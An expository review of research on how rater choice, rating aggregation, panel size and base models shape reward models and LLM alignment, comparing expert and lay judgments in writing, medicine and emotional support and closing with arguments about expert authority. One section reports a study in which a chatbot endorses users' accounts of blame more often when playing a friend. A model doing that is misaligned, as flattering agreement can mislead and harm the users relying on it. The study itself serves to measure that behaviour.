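In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) changed the raters more deliberately. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five AI responses to prompts about gender, scoring each response from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The responses came from a model without safety filtering, which the researchers had sometimes told to answer as a particular kind of person, such as an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy. Raters gave the same response different scores about 85% of the time.

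Some of the disagreement was between groups of raters. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Ali and colleagues describe this as men rating responses 18% less toxic, which overstates the difference. If half of the women called a response toxic, about 45% of the men would. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals.

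To see whether such differences affect a trained model, the researchers trained one model on women's toxicity ratings and another on an equal number of men's. They used emotional awareness ratings to compare liberals with conservatives, and White with Black participants, in the same way. They repeated each comparison with seven small "uncensored" models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the trained models' responses.

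On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than those trained on men's. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response showed emotional awareness. The share that did was 4.9 percentage points higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than for those trained on conservatives', and 4.6 points higher for models trained on White participants' ratings than for those trained on Black participants'.

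All three differences were statistically significant, but the seven women's models all learned from the same women and the seven men's models from the same men. Consistent results across the seven show that the effect doesn't depend on one unusual model, but not that a different sample of women and men would have produced it. Splitting the women at random into two groups and training a model on each would have helped. If those two models had also differed by about 0.03, gender would not have been the explanation.

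The results also depend on how GPT-4o-mini, an AI model, scored the responses. Black participants and conservatives had given higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower, possibly because these participants valued kinds of response that GPT-4o-mini doesn't count as emotionally aware. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with its scores 85% of the time on average, but members of each group didn't score the model trained on their own group's ratings. A Black user might find the model trained on Black participants' ratings more emotionally aware. The results therefore show that the groups' ratings produced somewhat different models, but not which group's model was better.

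Ali and colleagues also checked whether the choice of raters for one quality affected the model's performance on the other, and found no significant effect. The women's and men's models, which differed in toxicity, did not differ detectably in emotional awareness, and the other two pairs of models did not differ detectably in toxicity. Training on one quality did affect the other, since models trained on everyone's toxicity ratings also rose by 0.068 in emotional awareness.

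### Combining the ratings

How the researchers combined conflicting ratings mattered more than whether the raters were women or men. Ali and colleagues trained on the toxicity ratings in five ways, and compared each resulting model with the original:

| Treatment of conflicting ratings | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average them | 0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | 0.158 |
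| Take one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.084 more than majority voting did, which is more than twice the 0.035 difference between training on women's ratings and on men's. These figures are comparable because the same AI model scored toxicity on the same scale in both cases. The differences in emotional awareness can't be compared this way because a yes-or-no score behaves differently from a graded one. Other technical choices mattered too. A five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.044 more than a two-point one. In training for both qualities at once, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.139 more than group relative policy optimization, which compares several of the model's own responses with one another.

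Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives, but their results suggest a simpler explanation. Averaging erases disagreement as thoroughly as voting does, since each response ends up with one score, yet it did nearly as well as keeping all the ratings. Voting may have done worse because there was often no majority. Each response had about three raters and five possible scores. If the three gave it a 1, a 4 and a 5, the procedure picked one of those scores at random, which would explain why voting did hardly better than using one person's rating. An average of three ratings is a steadier estimate of how toxic people find a response.

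The amount of data also differed. Keeping every rating gave about three labels per response instead of one, while requiring unanimity threw out about 85% of the responses. Unanimity may have done poorly because it left too few examples, rather than because it removed dissent.

The lesson about voting probably applies to expert panels, because a panel of three using a five-point scale will run into the same ties. The other findings are less certain to apply, because the seven models were weak even for their time, and two did no better than guessing on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

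### Which chatbot a panel would pick

A simpler way to study the effect of raters is to let different people choose among finished models. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides data for this. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, talked with 21 chatbots about subjects they chose. They saw replies from up to four chatbots to each opening message and scored each reply from 1 to 100.

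When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random and ranked the chatbots by those people's scores, no chatbot clearly won, and support was spread fairly evenly over the top ten. The ranking also changed with where the participants came from. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, and Mistral 7B, a small French model, rose seven places among participants in Africa.

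Some of this movement comes from the subjects people raised. Zephyr 7B, another small model, did well in conversations about controversial topics and poorly when participants could talk about anything. Since participants in PRISM wrote their own prompts, changing the raters also changes what the chatbots have to answer, which doesn't happen when an expert panel judges a fixed set of items.

In another experiment, closer to the situation of a small panel, Kirk and colleagues drew panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from an American sample matched to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Each panel picked the chatbot it scored highest on average, and the researchers looked at how the whole sample had scored that chatbot. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a chatbot that the whole sample liked less. Larger panels appeared to do better by a demanding standard called first-order stochastic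 dominance, which means that for any minimum average score, a larger panel is at least as likely as a smaller one to pick a chatbot that reaches it.

The panel's make-up mattered as well as its size. Panels of 100 men made worse choices for the population than mixed panels of 100. Compared with mixed panels, panels of 100 White people seemed to make better choices for the population as a whole but worse ones for people who weren't White. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have thought all-White panels were an improvement.

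No panel could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular chatbot was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they chose among at most four chatbots.

The panels of ten did badly partly because they produced so little data. Each person had about six conversations and scored up to four replies at the start of each, which gave a panel only about eleven scores per chatbot. Ten experts who each scored hundreds of replies would identify their own favourite more reliably, though it might still differ from the population's. The experiment also only tested the choice between existing chatbots. Neither it nor jury learning, where changing the jurors altered some of the verdicts, trained a policy.

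### Opinions the raters never gave

A model might also learn a group's opinions on subjects that never came up from the group's preferences on those that did. For example, a panel that rated only the clarity of explanations could pass on its politics. Ali and colleagues found no spillover in their experiment, which is evidence against this, but only for two closely related qualities.

A very small, informal experiment with PRISM's data tested the idea. Researchers took about 600 preferences from each of four groups of participants: American, British, Chilean and Mexican. They used only conversations in which PRISM had not steered participants towards discussing values or controversial topics. They trained a separate copy of a half-billion-parameter language model on each country's preferences, then gave the four models questions from international opinion surveys and compared their answers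 with those of people in each country.

Opinions did not transfer reliably from the raters to the models. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the American and British models matched their own countries about 0.02 better than they matched the other three on average. The Chilean and Mexican models matched their own countries slightly worse than the others. All four results were compatible with no effect. Every model came closest to American and British opinion, including the two trained on Latin American preferences, so the original model's training probably mattered more than the 600 preferences.

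The two models differed faintly in style. The American model used more colons and the British one more question marks. Only three of 22 features differed reliably, and about one would be expected to by chance. A classifier used to tell the two models' writing apart was right 53% of the time, which is within the margin of error of guessing.

An experiment this small could easily miss a real effect, and a larger model might learn more from the same data. The issue is also less pressing for expert panels, because a psychiatrist who rates replies about suicide expresses professional standards directly, and the model can learn these without any hidden route.

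### What the base model contributes

Even before a rater has judged anything, a reward model has leanings from its base model, the language model it started as.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built from Meta's Llama with those built from Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work with this method, a reward model built from Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built from Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

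The new study found the same pattern across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. Reward models built from Llama gave higher ranks to words about individual goals, such as "success" and "skills", while those built from Gemma gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The difference was 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a moderate effect. On average, the ten top-ranked answers for a Gemma-based reward model included five relationship words and no words about individual goals, compared with 3.7 relationship words and 2.3 words about individual goals for a Llama-based one.

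To trace the difference to its origin, Christian and colleagues used the formula for a fully trained policy in reverse. Ordinarily a base model and a reward determine the policy. If one instead takes any two language models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the formula gives the reward that would turn the first into the second:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt and doesn't affect their order. The ratio has a practical flaw, because it can be huge for words that neither model would ever produce. The researchers therefore weighted its logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. With $p$ and $q$ as the probabilities of a word under the first and second model, the score is

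$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

Suppose the first model answers "Love" 40% of the time and the second 10%. The difference in log probability is −1.39, and the weighted score is −0.35. A meaningless fragment with a probability of one in a million under the first model and one in a billion under the second has a difference of −6.9, but its weighted score is practically zero.

With a small Gemma as the first model and a small Llama as the second, "Freedom" scored highest of all the answers in the shared vocabulary, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that the researchers tried, and the gap generally grew with model size. These were ordinary language models, so a reward model's raters could not have caused the difference. The instruction-tuned versions in this comparison had already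 received some training on human feedback, but the researchers found the same leanings in versions trained only to predict text.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the two base models, Llama and Gemma, with identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. When they varied the amount of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the Llama and Gemma versions close together. Reward models built from Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both at that point.

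No small panel could supply that much data, since 100,000 comparisons at ten minutes each would take nearly 17,000 hours. But it may not need to. The comparisons in these experiments were general-purpose, and few of them can have had much bearing on what the greatest thing ever is. A reward model has to fall back on what the base model learned when raters have given it little guidance. Far less data can be enough if raters judge the matter directly, as in LMCA, where 262 rated critiques more than halved the judge's ranking loss. The base model's influence is probably strongest on the questions a panel didn't cover, which is nearly all of them for a panel with a few hundred judgments.

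### Differences between finished reward models

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) examined whose opinions seven publicly available reward models reflect. Each model scored the possible answers to questions on which people disagree, and Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers people gave. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best reward model reached 0.930 for PRISM's participants as a whole and the worst 0.732. The match depended more on the reward model than on the group of people it was compared with.

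This doesn't isolate the effect of the base model, because the seven reward models also differed in their training data and methods. Some of the range may be an artefact of how widely each model spreads its scores. Suppose 60% of people choose the first of two answers. A reward model that scores that answer 0.2 higher than the other predicts that 55% will choose it, while one that scores it 4 higher predicts 98%. The model with the smaller gap looks much better aligned with the public, although both rank the same answer higher and would pick it every time in best-of-N selection.

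The seven reward models were more alike in which groups they matched best. On questions from American opinion surveys, the order of the groups had an average correlation of 0.67 between pairs of models. The correlation was high for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), but near zero for citizenship (0.05). The models best matched Southerners with less formal education. Elle also tried prompting the models to take a group's side, and found no evidence that this overcame their leanings.

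A lean shared by reward models from several developers is unlikely to come from any one set of raters. Similar pretraining text or overlapping preference data could cause it. So could the method of measuring it, since a group whose members are evenly divided will look close to any reward model that scores the answers about equally. Groups with more extreme political views matched poorly, which fits this last explanation.

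The figures of 0.40 for the base model and 0.035 for the raters can't be compared directly. The first is a difference in how reward models rank words, measured in standard deviations, and the second is a difference in toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. Christian and colleagues held the preference data fixed and changed the base model, while Ali and colleagues changed the preference data within each of their seven models. Finding out whether the base model or the raters matter more would require an experiment that varied both and measured the results in the same way.

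### From large groups to panels of three to ten

InstructGPT's result transfers most directly to expert panels, because one test on expert raters used the same measure. InstructGPT's reward models were 2.8 percentage points less accurate on contractors they hadn't trained on. Gu and colleagues tested two PhD researchers, and when each one's preferences were predicted with the other's reward model, accuracy fell by 2 points in one case and 5 in the other. These losses are similar, though a reward model's accuracy also depends on how hard the comparisons are.

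Ali and colleagues' group differences are a poor guide to small panels, because averaging over many people hides how much individuals vary. Within each of their groups, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44, so women disagreed with other women a great deal, and men with other men. Suppose that raters from one group vary in some standard with a standard deviation of $\tau$. The averages of two panels of $k$ raters, drawn at random from that group, will then typically differ by

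$$\tau\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

For two panels of 138, the number of Black participants in the study, this difference is $0.12\tau$. For panels of ten it is $0.45\tau$, and for panels of three it is $0.82\tau$, nearly seven times the figure for panels of 138. Two panels of three women could easily differ more than the average woman and the average man do. Balancing a panel of three by gender or politics therefore does little to make it typical. Experts may vary less than the public on some matters because they share training, which would make $\tau$ smaller but would not change how quickly the differences grow as panels shrink.

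The base model makes the effect of a small panel harder to see. Suppose a reward model gives a weak argument a score of 0.9 before training, and a developer trains two copies on the ratings of two different panels. If both copies then give it 0.85, their close agreement may only mean that neither panel supplied enough ratings to change the score much. If they give it 0.5 and 0.4, they agree less closely, but both panels' ratings have clearly lowered the score. A developer who retrains a reward model on several panels should therefore measure how far each panel moved the scores, and repeat the test with at least one other base model. If two panels' models agree when they share a base and disagree when they don't, the agreement came from the base.

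## Where experts and wider groups prefer different things

The choice between training on an expert panel and training on a wider group matters only for outputs that the two groups judge differently. To find those outputs, both groups have to judge the same set of outputs. Several teams have run such comparisons since 2025, but they did not train reward models on the judgments.

### Trained writers and general readers

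*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested how well AI models could imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The researchers paid 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write excerpts of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of these authors. Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions, including 20 samples of the author's work.

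Readers then saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt without knowing which was which. In one task they picked the better-written excerpt, and in another they picked the one closer to the author's style. Three of the 28 writers and about 20 general readers with college degrees judged each pair, and no writer judged their own work. For a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one model per author.

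The study reports its results as odds ratios, which divide the odds of readers choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of them choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability $p$, the ratio is

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

Because of the square, the ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them. A ratio of 0.13 suggests a preference of nearly eight to one for human writing, but it means that readers chose the human text about 73% of the time. The table gives each ratio with the share of choices it implies for the AI text:

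| What readers judged | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted models | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Style, prompted models | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Quality, fine-tuned models | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Style, fine-tuned models | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

With prompted models, the general readers favored the AI text and the writers disfavored it. The 95% intervals for quality were 0.06 to 0.28 for the writers and 1.53 to 2.15 for the general readers, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A reward model would have learned to score this kind of AI prose lower if trained on the writers' choices and higher if trained on the general readers'. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI text, though to different degrees.

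The writers preferred the fine-tuned AI's excerpts to the human ones, even though their own group had written the human ones. This counts against the explanation that they simply favoured their own school of writing. They seem instead to have disliked the marks of machine prose. The more strongly a software detector flagged an excerpt as AI-written, the less likely the writers were to choose it, and this effect was much weaker among general readers. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the effect before fine-tuning and almost none afterwards. People who have spent years learning to cut clichés will notice them more than other readers do, but that doesn't prove the other readers are wrong to enjoy the text.

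The general readers barely agreed on the quality of the prompted texts. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the writers. A model trained on the readers' pooled choices would learn a slight average preference from people who mostly disagreed.

### Patients, clinicians and crowd workers

Experts and patients have disagreed about which health advice is empathetic. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, collected 4,257 written consultations from 17 Chinese oncologists and had GPT-4 answer the same patients' questions. A panel of three oncologists and a panel of 20 cancer patients then rated both sets of replies. For questions about treatment decisions, the oncologists rated empathy "great" or "excellent" in 47% of the chatbot's replies and 30% of the physicians'. The patients gave those ratings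 to 17% of the chatbot's replies and 70% of the physicians'.

The patients also found only 51% of the chatbot's replies to these questions at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 93% of the physicians'. Yet the oncologists judged 97% of the chatbot's replies fully accurate, and 98% of the physicians'. Patients are the best judges of whether they trust a reply, but whether they should trust it depends on its medical accuracy. A developer who wants accurate replies would follow the oncologists' ratings here, while one who wants patients to feel cared for has more reason to follow the patients' ratings.

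This result is unusual. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that chatbots matched or beat physicians on empathy in nearly every study, whether the raters were patients, clinicians or third parties. Bai and colleagues' patients may have recognised the chatbot's style and rated it lower for that reason. Online participants in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* rated replies as more empathic when they believed a physician had written them, regardless of who had.

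In other studies, experts and wider groups have often agreed. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, showed AI and therapist answers to 150 users and 23 licensed therapists, and both groups rated the AI answers as clearer, more respectful and more supportive. Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, had 36 Nigerian health workers answer common questions with and without ChatGPT. A group of four clinicians and a group of eight women without clinical training both preferred the answers written with ChatGPT.

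People who agree on which reply is better may still disagree about what is wrong with each. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* had a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compare physicians' and a chatbot's advice about medicines. Each preferred the physician's reply in at least 97% of 70 cases, but the beginner found factual errors in 46% of the chatbot's replies, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. A reward model that has to choose among several flawed replies from one policy should penalize serious flaws more than minor ones, and easy comparisons between a physician and a weak chatbot provide little information about which flaws are serious.

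Emotional support raises a similar problem, because a reply can be pleasant to read and still do harm. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examined how often GPT-5.6 endorsed a user's account of what happened or who was to blame. The model answered about 3,000 Reddit posts three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. It endorsed the user's account 13 percentage points more often as a friend than as a therapist. Yet 94 members of the public rated a sample of the friend and therapist replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 respectively on a scale from 0 to 4. Training a reward model on such ratings would do little to discourage endorsement.

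Even when the researchers asked them to look for endorsement, lay raters often didn't find it where trained raters did. Two raters from a university counselling programme both found endorsement in 30 instances, and a majority of lay raters found it in 18 of those (60%). The trained raters may have been wrong about some of the other 12, since they agreed only moderately with each other on how much endorsement replies contained (0.40, where 1 is perfect). The average lay score matched the average trained score about equally well (0.41). Averages are steadier than single ratings, so this doesn't show that the public judges endorsement as well as trained raters do, but it makes the gap look smaller than the 60% suggests.

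Chi and colleagues also didn't ask the trained raters which reply was better overall. Agreeing with a user who really has been mistreated may be right. The study didn't follow anyone to see how the replies affected them.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared three communication experts with crowd workers on 200 supportive conversations. The experts agreed well about some qualities, such as whether a reply offered practical advice, and poorly about others. Crowd workers were only slightly more likely to agree with the experts on qualities where the experts agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.17). The link was much stronger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an AI model working from instructions and examples (0.67). A developer who wants expert judgments at scale may therefore do better with an AI judge checked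 against experts than with a crowd.

The groups may also be comparing AI with different alternatives. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of advice about type 2 diabetes, concludes that patients compare AI with having no information, while physicians compare it with adequate clinical care. The patients and physicians didn't rate the same outputs, so the study can't show how often this difference reverses a preference. But it suggests that some disputes would disappear if the instructions specified the same comparison for every rater.

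Lay people can also differ among themselves as much as they differ from experts. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India compared a cautious chatbot with one that readily prescribed medicine, and their preferences depended on their level of education. One participant asked why anyone would take time off work to see a doctor who prescribes nothing.

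### Learning from citations instead of a panel

Researchers judge one another's work when they decide what to cite. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations instead of hired raters to train a model to judge research. They made 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, and labelled the paper with significantly more citations in each pair as better. Human raters would have needed about 120,000 hours to make these comparisons at ten minutes each.

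The judge reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, reasons in writing and picks one. During training it makes several attempts at each pair and earns 1 for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one, and the training strengthens whatever led to the better attempts. In the tests, an answer counted only if the judge picked the same paper after the researchers swapped the order, so random guessing would score 25%. These are the results for a version built on the mid-sized model Qwen3-30B:

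| Which paper of a pair has | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| More citations (papers from 2025, after the training data end) | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Higher peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| More attention online | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4, a much larger model, scored 81.6% on the first test. The improvement on peer-review scores is the most interesting result, because reviewers usually judge a paper before it has many citations. Reviewers evidently also reward some of what the judge learned from citations.

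That may be quality, but citations also depend on other things. In an example that Tong and colleagues print, the judge correctly favours a paper on an optimisation algorithm over one on generating training data. Its stated reasons include the longer relevance of such algorithms, publication dates and "citation momentum". This is a sensible way to predict citations, but it doesn't address whether either paper is right, which the judge could hardly tell from an abstract. A useful tool in a crowded field will collect citations quickly, while a careful refutation or an idea ahead of its time may not. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that recognition can come late. They also compared papers linked to the same academic to check whether the judge was relying on famous names. Most of the improvement remained.

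Citation counts also give more weight to researchers who publish more. Someone who publishes ten papers a year contributes far more citations than someone who publishes one, much as prolific raters dominate a pooled dataset. People whom the research affects but who don't write papers, such as patients, contribute none.

Tong and colleagues then used a small version of the judge as a reward model. The policy reads a paper and proposes a group of follow-up ideas, the judge compares every pair of them, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

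$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{number of rivals beaten}}{\text{number of ideas in the group} - 1}$$

In 81.5% of comparisons, a majority of three leading AI models preferred the trained policy's ideas to those of the same model before training. A policy trained with an ordinary language model, not trained on citations, as the judge won 73.0% of the time, so the citation data added only 8.5 percentage points. Because AI models did the judging and nobody carried out the ideas, it isn't known whether researchers would cite the results.

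A judge trained on citations doesn't depend on three or five people, but it learns the habits of a whole profession instead. Gu and colleagues, by contrast, trained separate models on the individual tastes of two PhD researchers. Most expert fields have no equivalent of citations to train on. In therapy, for example, nobody keeps a public record of which replies to distressed people other therapists went on to imitate.

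### Testing judges against outcomes

When experts and a wider group disagree, later evidence can sometimes show who was right. If they disagree about which explanation of a prescription patients will follow correctly, a developer can give each explanation to half of a group of patients and count the mistakes. But no such test can settle whether clichés spoil a story. Sales would only show what buyers like, which the general readers' preferences already show.

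Many judgments of chatbot replies include a testable prediction. A developer could take pairs of replies on which experts and lay raters disagree, show each user one reply of a pair at random, and ask a week later whether the advice had helped. If the experts' choices helped 55% of users and the lay raters' choices 50%, the trial would need about 3,100 users for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a large sample for a panel study but a small one for a chatbot company. Researchers already run trials of this general kind. For example, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of an AI well-being app for college students.

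The trial can measure a reply's effects, but somebody still has to decide which effects matter more. For example, a reply that takes a user's side in a quarrel might improve their mood that evening but make a reconciliation less likely.

Without such tests, a developer cannot be sure that qualified people predict well. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) discusses a meta-analysis of how well clinicians predicted which patients would injure themselves after leaving hospital. The clinicians had rated 70% of the patients who later injured themselves as not at risk, and about 80% of those they rated as high-risk did not injure themselves. Teismann and colleagues describe the predictions as only slightly better than chance. If 15 patients in 100 went on to injure themselves, clinicians with these error rates would flag about 22 patients and identify four or five of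 the 15, while picking 22 patients at random would identify about three.

Clinicians look better in research on suicide deaths. In *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, Corke, Mullin and colleagues (2021) found that the odds of dying by suicide were 4.7 times as high among patients whom clinicians judged to be at higher risk as among other patients (95% interval 2.1 to 10.9). Clinical judgment is therefore somewhat informative, but suicide is so rare that most warnings are still wrong. Across the cohort studies in that analysis, which included statistical methods as well as clinicians, only 2.8% of the patients marked as high-risk died by suicide.

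None of this shows that lay people would predict better. Testing that requires both groups to make predictions about the same cases. *Accuracy of individual and combined risk-scale items* collected risk estimates from clinicians and from the patients themselves after 483 episodes of self-harm. The researchers could check every estimate against what happened over the next six months, when 30% of the episodes were followed by another hospital visit for self-harm. AI developers could copy this design. The psychiatrists on Jafari and colleagues' panel rated how likely each chatbot reply was to cause harm, but the users were imaginary, so nobody could check the ratings against real outcomes.

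Testing can also change a profession's standards. Teismann and colleagues point out that English guidelines now advise clinicians against using broad categories of low, medium and high risk to predict suicide or decide who gets treatment. A reward model trained on clinicians who still sort patients this way would learn a practice that evidence has already discredited.

### From expertise to authority

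Suppose the tests show that the experts do judge better. It may seem obvious that the model should then follow them, but the argument needs three premises:

1. Some answers are better than others.
2. Some people can tell which answers are better more reliably than other people can.
3. The people who can tell should be the ones who decide.

The first two premises are clearly true for advice about medicines, but even the first is doubtful for prose style, so the argument may fail there before the question of who should decide arises.

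The philosopher David Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, grants the first two premises even in politics but rejects the third. He calls the step from knowing better to having a right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy", and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He doubts that a general appeal to expertise can supply the further principle needed to connect the two, because he thinks a justification for ruling over people must be one they could reasonably accept, and reasonable people may doubt that the supposed experts are experts.

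Estlund developed the point in a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan replied that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us", and that a majority bosses people around as much as a panel of economists would. This is a fair criticism of the view that replacing experts with the public removes the problem. If a chatbot learns to write the prose that 57% of general readers prefer, the other 43% have to put up with it. But Caplan's answer works only if the experts do know best, and the record on self-injury shows why experts should have to show that they do.

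A stronger reply is that a reward model for a narrow tool has no authority over anyone. The philosopher David Enoch explains in *On Estlund's democratic authority* that a state has authority if its commands can create duties, and legitimacy if it may issue and enforce those commands.

A program that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations creates no duties and enforces nothing. People use it to learn what a competent pharmacist would think, so the public's average opinion would be useless to them. Estlund could accept this, since he says in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that some bosses are legitimate and that his question can have a good answer.

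A profession's standard can also have backing from outside the profession. Teismann and colleagues note that clinicians in many countries are legally expected to explore a patient's suicidal thoughts carefully and act reasonably on what they learn, but are typically not required to predict suicide. A tool that helps trainees practise such conversations could properly follow that standard, even though clinicians are poor at predicting suicide.

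The reply is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, whose users haven't asked for a psychiatrist's or a novelist's standard and may not know that the model learned one. It is weaker still if an insurer uses the same scores to decide whose treatment to pay for, because patients can ignore a chatbot's advice but not that decision. A tool also follows a profession's standard only if its raters apply that standard rather than their own. When one psychiatrist requires every response to say it comes from an AI and another doesn't, at least one of them is going beyond what the profession has agreed.
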